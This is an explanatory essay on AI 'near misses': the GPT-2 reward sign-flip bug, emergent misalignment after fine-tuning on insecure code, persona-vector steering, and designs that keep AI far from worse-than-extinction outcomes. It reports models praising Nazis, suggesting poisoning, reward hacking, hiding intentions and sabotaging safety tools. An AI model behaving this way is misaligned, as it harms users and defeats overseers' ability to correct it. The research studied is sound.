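| Kind of text | r | P | Intended (r − P) | Fully reversed (−r + P) | With the bug (−r − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
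| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Fluent and obscene | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 10 | −10 | **10** | −10 |

The highest number in each of the last three columns is in bold. Only the bug favours fluent obscenity.

#### What the model wrote, and why nobody stopped it

The obscenity came from the raters' instructions. Ziegler and colleagues had asked them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even when its sentiment was positive. The reward model therefore gave such text very low scores, which became the highest scores after the flip. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

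The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The raters had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to halt production.

The result, which Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output", was the worst possible only by the reward model's standards. The reward model scored the tone of a sentence or so, and the worst GPT-2 could do was write something offensive. Still, every condition for a harmful sign flip held on that small scale: the reward model had learned the raters' rule well, the penalty kept GPT-2 fluent, and nobody caught the error in time. The case is good evidence that professionals can make this mistake and end up with a system that competently does the opposite of what they intended. It is much weaker evidence about whether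 the mistake would survive in an AI that could do serious damage, since people would have far more reason to watch one.

Researchers have also deliberately reversed an objective. They set a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it, and it generated toxic molecules.

### How likely is it in a powerful AI?

A user called Anirandis started the LessWrong debate. Anirandis had thought that outcomes worse than death would require something like a negative miracle, but after reading OpenAI's account, asked whether a bug was still so unlikely to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe.

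The lowest estimate came from a commenter who had made sign errors many times and found that the system usually failed to learn. This commenter considered an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of the intended objective, and put the chance that it kills everyone before anyone notices at under one in a million. The estimate is for a case where the objective has already been reversed, so the overall chance would be smaller. The commenter did not calculate this figure, and went no lower than one in a million out of caution about using smaller probabilities.

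A second commenter started at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered this to roughly 1 in 30,000 in response to the first commenter's argument. That is still about 33 times the first commenter's estimate, but the two numbers may describe different events, because the second commenter did not say whether theirs assumed that a flip had occurred. The second commenter went no lower mainly because such a flip had already happened at least once, in an important system at a major AI company. They thought more care in future might reduce the chance by only a factor of ten or so. The first commenter agreed that a flip would happen again, but did not expect it to have a large effect on the world.

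The OpenAI case therefore settles less than the second commenter hoped. It shows that flips occur, which nobody in the exchange denied. The commenters disagreed about whether a flip could go unnoticed in an AI powerful enough to matter. OpenAI's researchers found theirs the next time they looked, which supports the less worried side.

#### Goals that arrive after the skills

The first commenter was less confident about an AI that learns a great deal about the world before it receives its goal as code, which it takes literally. A reversed goal would not stop this AI from learning, because it has already learned what it needs. The commenter seriously doubted that AI would develop this way, and added that if it did, its makers would struggle to write down the right goal in the first place.

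GPT-2 falls somewhere between the two cases. It had learned English from web pages before it received any reward, and the penalty preserved its English while the reversed reward changed what it wrote. Developers still usually train language models in this order, with general knowledge first and desired behaviour later. The estimate for an AI that starts from nothing doesn't carry over to these models directly. The literal-goal case doesn't fit them either, since they do not read the reward as an instruction and set out to obey it. (Small changes in training can also reverse a language model's good behaviour without any sign error, but by a different route.)

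#### Whether anyone would notice in time

Dach thought the error in the OpenAI case would be clear very early in training, when even a more advanced system would still be too weak to pose the usual problems of controlling powerful AI. Anirandis asked whether a flipped AI could pretend to be friendly until its makers released it. Another commenter thought not, because deception is a skill that takes time to learn, and an AI trained on a reversed goal from the start would behave badly for a time before it was able to hide it. This reply, too, is weaker if the AI learns its skills before it acquires the reversed goal.

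Early signs help only if someone is watching for them. One commenter pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, needed only hours of training, so an error might take full effect while the person in charge was briefly out of the room. Another expected the serious risks to begin during training, when an AI learns most and has the most computing power. Because that computing power is expensive, companies have a strong reason to keep training through the night. The same commenter thought OpenAI's researchers had been right to go to bed, given how little GPT-2 could do.

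Anirandis came to worry more about errors after training, when an AI is already capable. A commenter called Gwern had described a programmer who changes the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database and forgets to update every program that reads it. A system that keeps learning while in use could then start working against its own target. This is more worrying than the better-known idea of a cosmic ray striking a memory chip and flipping the bit that stores a number's sign, because error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit but not a wrong setting entered by a programmer.

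Dach wanted developers to design advanced AI so that even several of their own researchers, working to cause a disaster, could not flip the sign of its objective. Dach gave no independent reason to think developers would meet this standard. Anirandis preferred a design, for example one with a decoy term, whose lowest-scoring outcome is no worse than death, so that an undetected flip would do less harm.

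### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine what you do. A stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. You think the claim is almost certainly false. Most people would refuse to pay, although the threatened harm is so large that it outweighs $5 even when multiplied by a tiny probability.

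The commenter who gave the one-in-a-million estimate thought that worrying about sign flips because of it would be the same mistake. If pressed, this commenter would also put the chance that the mugger was telling the truth at about one in a million, since it is hard to make a million statements of that kind and be wrong about only one. An estimate that comes from reluctance to go lower is a poor basis for action, because the same reluctance would lead to the same estimate for every far-fetched threat.

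Anirandis replied that one in a million is huge compared with the chance that a mugger is God. The second commenter said the 1 in 30,000 figure was based on something more concrete, a bug that had really occurred. Someone else objected to the comparison itself, arguing that people have a good reason to refuse muggers because giving in to threats invites more of them, whereas a software bug involves no extortion. The first commenter answered that they would also ignore Pascal's original wager, in which the stakes are eternity in heaven or hell and nobody is making a threat.

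The charge is strongest when the case for acting depends on astronomical stakes, but a precaution that takes little effort can be justified without them. Suppose a sign flip would be only as bad as the deaths of 8 billion people. At a probability of 1 in 30,000, the expected loss is about 267,000 deaths, and at one in a million it is 8,000. Either would justify many hours of checking code. If the true probability is one in a trillion, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a death, and only much larger stakes could justify much effort. The strength of the charge therefore depends on whether the OpenAI case supports a probability anywhere near the commenters' estimates for a powerful AI, and the difference between GPT-2 and such an AI makes that very uncertain.

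The commenters also disagreed about the downsides of taking precautions. One suggested that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. The first commenter agreed that such checks were sensible for anyone writing an advanced AI's code, but pointed out that the people worried about sign flips would mostly have to persuade others to do them. Machine-learning researchers who heard the warning might conclude that concerns about AI risk were crazy, and the commenter thought this harm would outweigh the benefit of the extra checks, even if the risk was 1 in 30,000.

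## Language models whose good behaviour reverses after small changes in training

Researchers have found that a little extra training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a well-behaved language model hostile on unrelated subjects. This can happen even though language models have no written value function whose sign a programmer could flip. Developers teach them to behave well mainly through examples and ratings of their answers, which adjust billions of parameters that nobody sets by hand. If a small change can turn good behaviour into its opposite even in these systems, a near miss might not require a coding error like the one that made GPT-2 obscene.

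### Insecure code and hostile answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an effect they had found by accident while studying fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), their dataset contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw and did not mention it. After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes told users that AIs should enslave humans. It also praised the Nazis, and suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

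The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the effect is because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the researchers chose the eight questions after seeing the model's answers, for their interesting behaviour.

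The flawed code alone does not explain the hostility. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described a comparison in which the users asked for insecure code and gave a reason for wanting it. A model trained on these examples showed almost no hostility elsewhere. The hostile model also still refused most dangerous requests, unlike a "jailbroken" model, which complies with them.

Evans offers a tentative explanation. A helpful assistant would rarely slip a security flaw into a beginner's code, but a malicious one might do so often. Each example therefore pushes the model a little towards malice, and nothing in the data pushes back. Made-up numbers show how this could add up. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that each example is twice as likely to come from a malicious assistant as from a helpful one. After n examples the odds are

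(1/1,000) × 2^n

and after ten examples they are about even. If the user had asked for the flawed code, a helpful assistant would have written it too, so the factor would be about 1 instead of 2 and the odds would hardly move. Real training does not calculate odds, and it changes a model much more gradually, but the example shows why similar code can have such different effects.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a later paper from another research group, found that models can learn to be malicious only about code, but that general malice is a more stable and efficient solution. It also notes that experts in a survey had failed to predict the broad effect.

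Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced more hostility than training on bad code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. They also saw the effect when they used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, to reward wrong answers.

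### One direction, many traits

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared its activations before and after fine-tuning. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break them down into features, which are directions in the space of activations that ideally each represent a recognisable idea. From 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen on the test questions, then turned these up or down to see which changed the answers.

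Ten features had the strongest effect. The researchers called the strongest the "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the hostile versions behave better. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a more direct way of finding such directions in 2025. It calls them persona vectors, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one. Researchers start with a plain description of a trait, such as "evil". They record the model's activations, h, while it displays the trait and while it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

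v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

They can then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* reports that adding the "evil" vector led to unethical answers and adding another led to excessive flattery.

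A simplified calculation shows how one direction can shift several tendencies at once. Suppose later layers compute each tendency as a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, with different weights w for each tendency. Adding αv to the activations then changes each tendency by α × (w · v). If w · v is 0.8 for recommending crimes, 0.5 for seeking power and 0 for making factual errors, setting α to 2 raises the first by 1.6 and the second by 1, and leaves the third unchanged. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied the toxic persona feature, which increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A different feature, for sarcasm and satire, increased factual errors.

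Researchers disagree about whether all hostile models share a direction. In slides from November, Soligo (2025) reported that removing a single vector re-aligned models that had learned from insecure code, bad medical advice or extreme sports tips. Vectors from different hostile models had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite).

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in one open model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. A version of the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction cut this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. These results are inconsistent with a single axis from good to evil.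 Some kinds of bad training seem to share a direction, while others produce similar behaviour in a different way.

### Which models change, and on which questions

The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Smaller models can also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent in 99% of cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility varied greatly. The two newest were the least susceptible, though newer models did not always do better than older ones.

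Li and colleagues found that the models' answers became less hostile the further a test question was from the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measured this distance using the activations of the model before fine-tuning. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The correlations come from the layer that gave the best result in each case, though the pattern appeared across many layers. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with human ratings. When the researchers rewrote the training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

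These results are evidence against a complete reversal of the model's values. If training had flipped the sign of the model's value function, the reversal would apply to every question, even those very unlike the training data.

### Undoing the change

Wang and colleagues found that the change was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of its answers misaligned, but this version was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

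A later test makes the recovery look less impressive. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained an open model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to restore the model's good behaviour, and it resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again.

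Developers may also be able to stop training before the hostility appears. In one run, Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no statistically significant loss of alignment. Evans had reported a visible gap between models trained on insecure and secure code very early in training. Both findings can be true if the early change is too small for Schreiber and Goldstein's test to detect. Wang and colleagues have some evidence of this. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona became more active even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

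Misalignment may be harder to undo when it starts with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it was more likely to remove safety checks and to answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have.

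Anthropic reported a more worrying case in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental model, trained on coding environments from Claude's development, that hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, standard training on human feedback only partly corrected the model, which behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded the problem was gone.

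Anthropic also tried to prevent misalignment with "inoculation prompts", which tell a model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so it can learn to cheat without learning to be malicious. This resembles the comparison in which users asked for insecure code. In another experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, a similar method cut misalignment in a smaller OpenAI model from about 20% to about 3%, though suitable prompts could still bring the bad behaviour back.

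### Villains and minimisers

Nardo (2023) conjectured in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* that training a language model to have a good property makes it easier to draw out the exact opposite. Evans found that models with no training in good conduct became misaligned at least as easily, so emergent misalignment does not depend on such training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, which fits the conjecture better. But a model with a higher initial score has more room to decline, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that some models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

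The hostile answers look more like imitation than reversal. Turning up the toxic persona made GPT-4o write like what Wang and colleagues call a "comically evil" character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant part of a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned.

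*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a competing explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes repeating the fine-tuning with an extra objective that preserves this ability, to see whether the assistant still moves towards harmful characters. If the hostility disappeared, the model would look more like one of Dach's broken AIs than a competently hostile one.

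Even a competent villain is a long way from an AI that minimises human value. Suppose a bored user asks for suggestions, and V is 10 for good advice, −10 for dangerous advice and −100 for the most harmful reply the model could write. A model that gives dangerous advice 20% of the time and good advice otherwise has an average score of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

A minimiser would score −100 every time. It would also have no reason to refuse to help with a serious crime, whereas the insecure-code model usually refused.

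Inconsistency matters even more for long plans. If a plan required ten hostile decisions in a row, and a model made each one independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of completing the plan would be about 1 in 10 million. At 40%, the rate for the models trained on bad advice, it would be about 1 in 10,000. The real chance could be much higher, because a model that has started to play a character often keeps playing it. Reliable hostility over a long task would therefore be much stronger evidence of danger than a single shocking answer.

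### What the experiments add to the near-miss argument

Models whose good behaviour reverses after a small change in training give limited support to the third premise of the near-miss argument, that some errors leave an AI with goals that still involve minds but make those minds' lives bad. Some of these models retain information about what people want and what hurts them, but use it to give harmful advice. Many also keep their other skills, as GPT-2 kept its ability to write English after its sign flip. The way these models become harmful is closer to Sotala and Gloor's worry that an AI might learn the human taste for cruelty than to a sign flip. Human writing contains many cruel characters, and a powerful AI that acted like one of them could cause great suffering without trying to minimise anything.

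Chatbot answers cannot show whether the other three premises are true. These concern whether an alien AI would need minds, whether an AI with nearly human values would create them in enormous numbers, and whether a powerful AI would repeat one error everywhere.

The results also don't show that a language model has an accurate value function that could be reversed. The page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes emergent misalignment as mildly good news, because if bad behaviours come together, training a model to be good in one area may improve it in others. But the page expresses doubt that the "goodness" direction inside a model is real goodness, or that a superintelligence pursuing it would produce a good future. If that doubt is justified, the opposite direction is probably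 only a rough guide to the worst outcome. *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether good is a natural concept, includes the more optimistic claim that recent models have grasped what it means to be good. If that claim is true, the models would be better guides to human values, but an exact reversal would be more dangerous.

### Telling the two apart

A better experiment would offer choices on which a villain and a minimiser disagree. Most tests of emergent misalignment ask open questions and grade the answers for harm, and either kind of AI could do badly on them. The following outcomes would separate the two:

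| Outcome | V | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish and the AI serves them | 100 | A well-aligned AI |
| People live comfortably under the AI's rule | 40 | A villain who wants power |
| Everyone dies quickly and the AI gains nothing | 0 | None of the three |
| People suffer without end and the AI is switched off | −100 | An AI that minimises V |

Researchers could have a model rank several hundred outcomes like these before and after harmful fine-tuning, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A complete reversal would give a correlation close to −1, and random answers would give one close to 0. A villain's ranking should differ from the original mainly on outcomes that affect the AI's own power. The lowest-ranked outcomes would matter most for near misses, since a model could reverse its preferences among ordinary outcomes and still prefer extinction to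 endless torment.

Researchers could usefully compare the fine-tuned model with the original model instructed to play a villain. If both ranked outcomes in the same way, imitation would be the simpler explanation. Li and colleagues' results suggest including outcomes very unlike the training data, because a real reversal should extend to those too. A ranking is only text, so researchers would also need to give the model long tasks in a simulated environment and see whether it worked towards the outcomes it ranked highest, even to its own disadvantage.

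## Keeping AI designs far from worse-than-extinction outcomes

Tests can show that a finished model has turned hostile, but developers could also choose a design that would do limited harm even if an error reversed its goals. To do this, they could follow Yudkowsky's principle of hyperexistential separation, under which an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to something worse than the paperclip outcome. The distance between two designs is how much has to go wrong to turn one into the other, so they are close if one small mistake, such as a changed sign or a missing line of code, is enough.

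### Narrow targets and a wide berth

Yudkowsky's argument begins with developers who have done something extraordinarily hard. They have written down V, the exact value function of humanity, and put it in an AI, but they aren't certain that the AI will pursue it as they intend. The AI they want maximises V. Its neighbour, one sign away, maximises −V, and they have already done most of the work of building that one too, because a complete description of what people value includes what they would hate most. Yudkowsky treats this as one case of a general hazard, in which telling a system what to avoid makes it easier for the system to end up there. (It also shows anyone who wants to threaten the AI which threat would work best.)

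The argument also depends on worse-than-extinction outcomes being rare. Most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky contrasts them with Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last few humans alive to torture them. An AI like that has to aim for particular, very bad outcomes. Few goals do this, so worse-than-extinction outcomes seem rare to Yudkowsky, and he hopes they are.

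Worse-than-extinction outcomes are easier to avoid if few AI designs lead to them. If each mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping through, an outcome that requires three independent mistakes has a one in a billion chance of happening, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an outcome that requires only one. This calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, but at OpenAI a single refactor changed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Developers should therefore judge their distance from these outcomes by the number of separate causes of error required, not the number of lines of code that would have to change.

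The claim about small targets is most plausible when an AI causes suffering deliberately. The AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds never seeks bad outcomes, but there may be very many ways to get a happy creature's brain slightly wrong. The target could therefore be much larger than Yudkowsky supposes for an AI that sets out to create minds.

### Why extinction stays close

Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can keep AI designs equally far from ordinary extinction. He argues that an AI powerful enough to change the world's prospects decisively would destroy the world without its internal limits, so a small error could cause extinction. He writes that "a simple negative miracle" turns something that could save the world into something that "(merely) destroys it".

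Developers therefore have to rely on preventing errors to avoid extinction. Yudkowsky compares this to how people think about calculators. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, but engineers just make sure the calculator works instead of redesigning arithmetic to move the two apart. He thinks this may be the best anyone can do about extinction, because so many of the designs near any useful one are fatal. To avoid outcomes worse than extinction, developers can try to prevent errors and also start from a design whose likely errors are less terrible.

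He assumes that a single AI has to be extremely powerful. If many weaker systems could do the same work, extinction might be further away too.

### Leaving out the information

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy for early systems is a task AI, which carries out limited jobs and never represents human values in full. It avoids all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. If they ask it to build a dam and approve the use of one site, some steel and some electricity, it won't poison the river, because they haven't approved that. It doesn't need to know why people object to poisoned rivers, or how much worse they consider torture.

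A simplified goal for this AI is U = T − I, where T is progress on the dam and I is the size of the AI's unapproved effects. If an error reverses U, the AI maximises I − T, so it changes the world as much as it can and leaves the dam unbuilt. If an error deletes I, the AI maximises T alone and may cover the planet in dams. Either error could kill everyone, but the goal has no term for suffering. As Yudkowsky points out, removing parts of U and then reversing the rest would not make the AI aim for anything worse than paperclips.

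A lot depends on how the AI measures its effects. It cannot treat every displaced atom as important, so it has to decide which differences between states of the world matter. Critics of this kind of design have noted that existing proposals usually use what people value to decide this. If the measure gave most weight to changes in people's lives, an AI maximising I might try to change those lives as drastically as possible. But it would have no preference for making them worse over making them better, so it would still be less dangerous than an AI maximising −V.

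#### One label for "dead" and "worse than dead"

A task AI may still have to learn from people which effects to avoid. Yudkowsky suggests that the people who label its training examples should not distinguish between death and fates worse than death. Both get the same "bad" label, while lesser harms get a label that tells the AI to describe them to its operators. Applied to the dam, the scheme might look like this:

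| Outcome | V | Label | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam works and nobody is hurt | 60 | Acceptable | 1 |
| The dam works but a village has to move | 40 | Tell the operators | 0 |
| Everyone dies quickly | 0 | Bad | −1 |
| Everyone suffers without end | −100 | Bad | −1 |

After a sign flip, an AI that had learned V would choose endless suffering. For an AI that had learned from the labels, the flipped scores would be −1, 0, 1 and 1. It would aim for the two outcomes at the bottom of the table but could not tell them apart.

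An AI choosing among outcomes that all carry the "bad" label would most likely decide by effort. Killing everyone is probably easier than keeping them alive in torment forever, so an AI with any tendency to save resources would choose extinction. Even if it chose at random among a million such outcomes, ten of which involved endless suffering, the chance of it choosing one of those ten would be 1 in 100,000.

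The AI gives up little information in exchange. If the four outcomes are equally common in the training examples, a full ranking carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about which outcome is which. The three labels carry

¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits

The missing half bit is the information that distinguishes extinction from torment. An AI building a dam has little use for this information, but an AI whose goal was reversed would need it to find the worst outcome.

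#### How the ranking could leak back

Yudkowsky warns that V might still get into the AI in some subtler way. One possibility is through the AI's confidence. A system that learns from labels usually gives each outcome a probability of being "bad". A few people might hesitate to call painless extinction bad, but nobody would hesitate with endless torture, so the system might learn probabilities of 97% and 99.9%. If an error made the AI seek the highest probability of "bad", it would choose torture. Designers could prevent this by treating all probabilities above, say, 90% as equal.

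Something similar happened in OpenAI's experiment with cheerful text. The raters only picked the best continuation, yet the reward model learned to score sexually explicit text very low. Such choices give more information about the bottom of a ranking than Yudkowsky's labels would, since his scheme always labels both death and torture "bad". Still, the experiment shows that a system can learn a distinction that nobody explicitly made.

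#### What the AI would no longer care about

An unsigned comment beneath Yudkowsky's page questions whether an AI can learn what people value without learning what they hate, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to learn human values as a whole. Yudkowsky rejects that goal for early systems because anything that can identify all of V can also identify its lowest point. The single label is less vulnerable to this objection because the AI in the example knows that death is bad and lacks only a ranking of the very worst outcomes.

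Another commenter on the page objects that an AI with one label would be indifferent between causing extinction and causing something worse, and would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The commenter accepts that the seriousness of this problem depends on how often such choices come up.

The trade-off depends on the chance f that an error reverses the AI and the chance q that a correctly working AI can only choose between extinction and endless suffering. An AI with the full ranking causes endless suffering with a probability of about f. For an AI that has a single label and picks at random when forced to choose, the probability is about q/2. The single label is therefore safer when q is less than 2f, which means below 1 in 15,000 if f is 1 in 30,000. Such a choice is hard to imagine outside a war or a deliberate threat, so q is probably that low. But the single label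 would be a poor guide for an AI that had to make many smaller decisions about dying patients.

### Mistakes that depend on human preferences

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what an AI's goals contain. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of Google's DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI apply similar reasoning to anything an AI learns about people. They use "human model" to mean a model an AI learns from what people say they want, what they do or approve of, or how they think. One example is an accurate predictor of whether people will accept a proposal.

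Developers may build something slightly different from what they planned, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every design close to the plan to be safe. They expect bugs to change how an AI's behaviour depends on its knowledge. If the AI knows little about people, its mistakes will have little to do with what people love or fear. If a bug turned an AI with a limited task into one that pursues some objective without limit, they would much rather the objective were abstract, like solving puzzles, than tied to human preferences, especially if its sign might be wrong. They conclude that, whatever the overall risk from bugs, human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, because those outcomes depend on information about people.

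Human models could also make mistakes harder to find. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. That is decent evidence that they are good if the AI knows about trains and nothing about people. But if it has learned what people approve of, its designs may be better at winning approval than at moving passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject, whose marks become less informative as they rise.

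A human model might cause suffering even when working as intended, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person could itself be sentient. Kumar and Garrabrant use Nick Bostrom's term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of such minds.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not want researchers to abandon human models, only to put more effort into doing without them, and they acknowledge the difficulties. An AI that can prove theorems or build things atom by atom does not make the future good unless someone decides what to use it for. A transit system is for people, so the task of designing one is hard even to describe without mentioning them. Even puzzles contain information about the people who made them. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early whether to model people very well or not at all, which fits the near-miss argument.

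### What oversight requires

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that AI might be safer if it worked on physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing. He also thought AI could do some scientific work without modelling people, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he thought safety would usually require human oversight, and an AI is likely to learn about people while satisfying its overseers.

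People can oversee an AI by checking only its results, or by also judging how it reached them. Results in physics contain little information about people, but judgements of reasoning contain much more, unless there is a standard of good reasoning that is independent of humans. In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah accepted that feedback on reasoning gives an AI more information about people than he had realised. He still thought that giving up this feedback would be a serious loss, because an AI might reason in ways nobody would want if people didn't teach it how to reason.

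He also doubted that an AI would stay ignorant about people. A physics AI somewhat smarter than humans might be safe because it knew too little about people to deceive them. A far more capable one with goals of its own might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about people. Its ignorance would then no longer protect its developers, and they would not have taught it to respect their wishes.

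Garrabrant saw only a small chance that AI without human models would be enough to save the world, but thought the idea deserved far more attention than it was getting. His main reason had changed since 2019, and he now thought it would be easier to check that an AI was not thinking about people at all than that its thoughts about them were innocent. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

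The two of them were mostly discussing deception and loss of control, and their disagreement looks different if some outcomes are far worse than extinction. Suppose oversight that relies on human models cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Count a good future as 1, extinction as 0 and the worse outcome as −k. Oversight then adds about 0.1 to the expected value and subtracts about 0.0001 × k, so it is better unless k exceeds about 1,000. A classical utilitarian who thinks the worst future is about as bad as the best is good would choose oversight, but someone with strongly suffering-focused values might not.

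### Models that already know what people hate

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers train today's leading models on human text, which includes memoirs of torture, medical descriptions of pain and much fiction about cruelty. A model that can discuss these subjects sensibly has to represent in some form what suffering is.

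*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post that started a long debate among alignment researchers, makes the stronger claim that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as accurately as an average person and can state its judgments in words anyone can check. The post does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the difference. If this is even roughly true, developers have already lost separation in knowledge for this type of AI.

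Some developers go further and train models on written statements of values. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and says that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). The company acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that the model's outputs may not always live up to the document.

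The text clearly affects what a model knows. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not part of its standing instructions. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The version it later published is more than 35,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long.

A constitution does not assign a number to every possible future, so it is not a value function. By Yudkowsky's standard, it is still a step in the wrong direction, because it is meant to make the model act on a rich description of good and bad. Ranking responses also works against the single label, because a model whose trainers compare two terrible answers learns which is worse. However, the trainers are only ranking answers in a conversation, and even the worst of those is far from the worst possible future.

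Anthropic explains its values at length because it expects explanations to make good values more likely to take hold. If it is right, the constitution makes many kinds of failure less likely, including ordinary extinction, and that benefit could easily outweigh a slightly greater risk of reversal. Discarding the constitution would not restore separation from worse-than-extinction outcomes, because a model trained on human text already has plenty of villains to imitate, whether or not it has been trained in good conduct.

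### Knowledge without the motive

A toxicologist may know which poisons cause the most pain and have no wish to use them. An AI might also know what people hate without any of its goals depending on that knowledge. Suppose it uses its beliefs to predict what each action will lead to, and its goals to score the results. A sign flip in the goals changes the scores and leaves the beliefs alone. If the goals only concern a dam, a reversed AI with an encyclopaedic knowledge of torture still has no reason to torture anyone for its own sake. (It might do so as a means to something else, for example to carry out a threat.)

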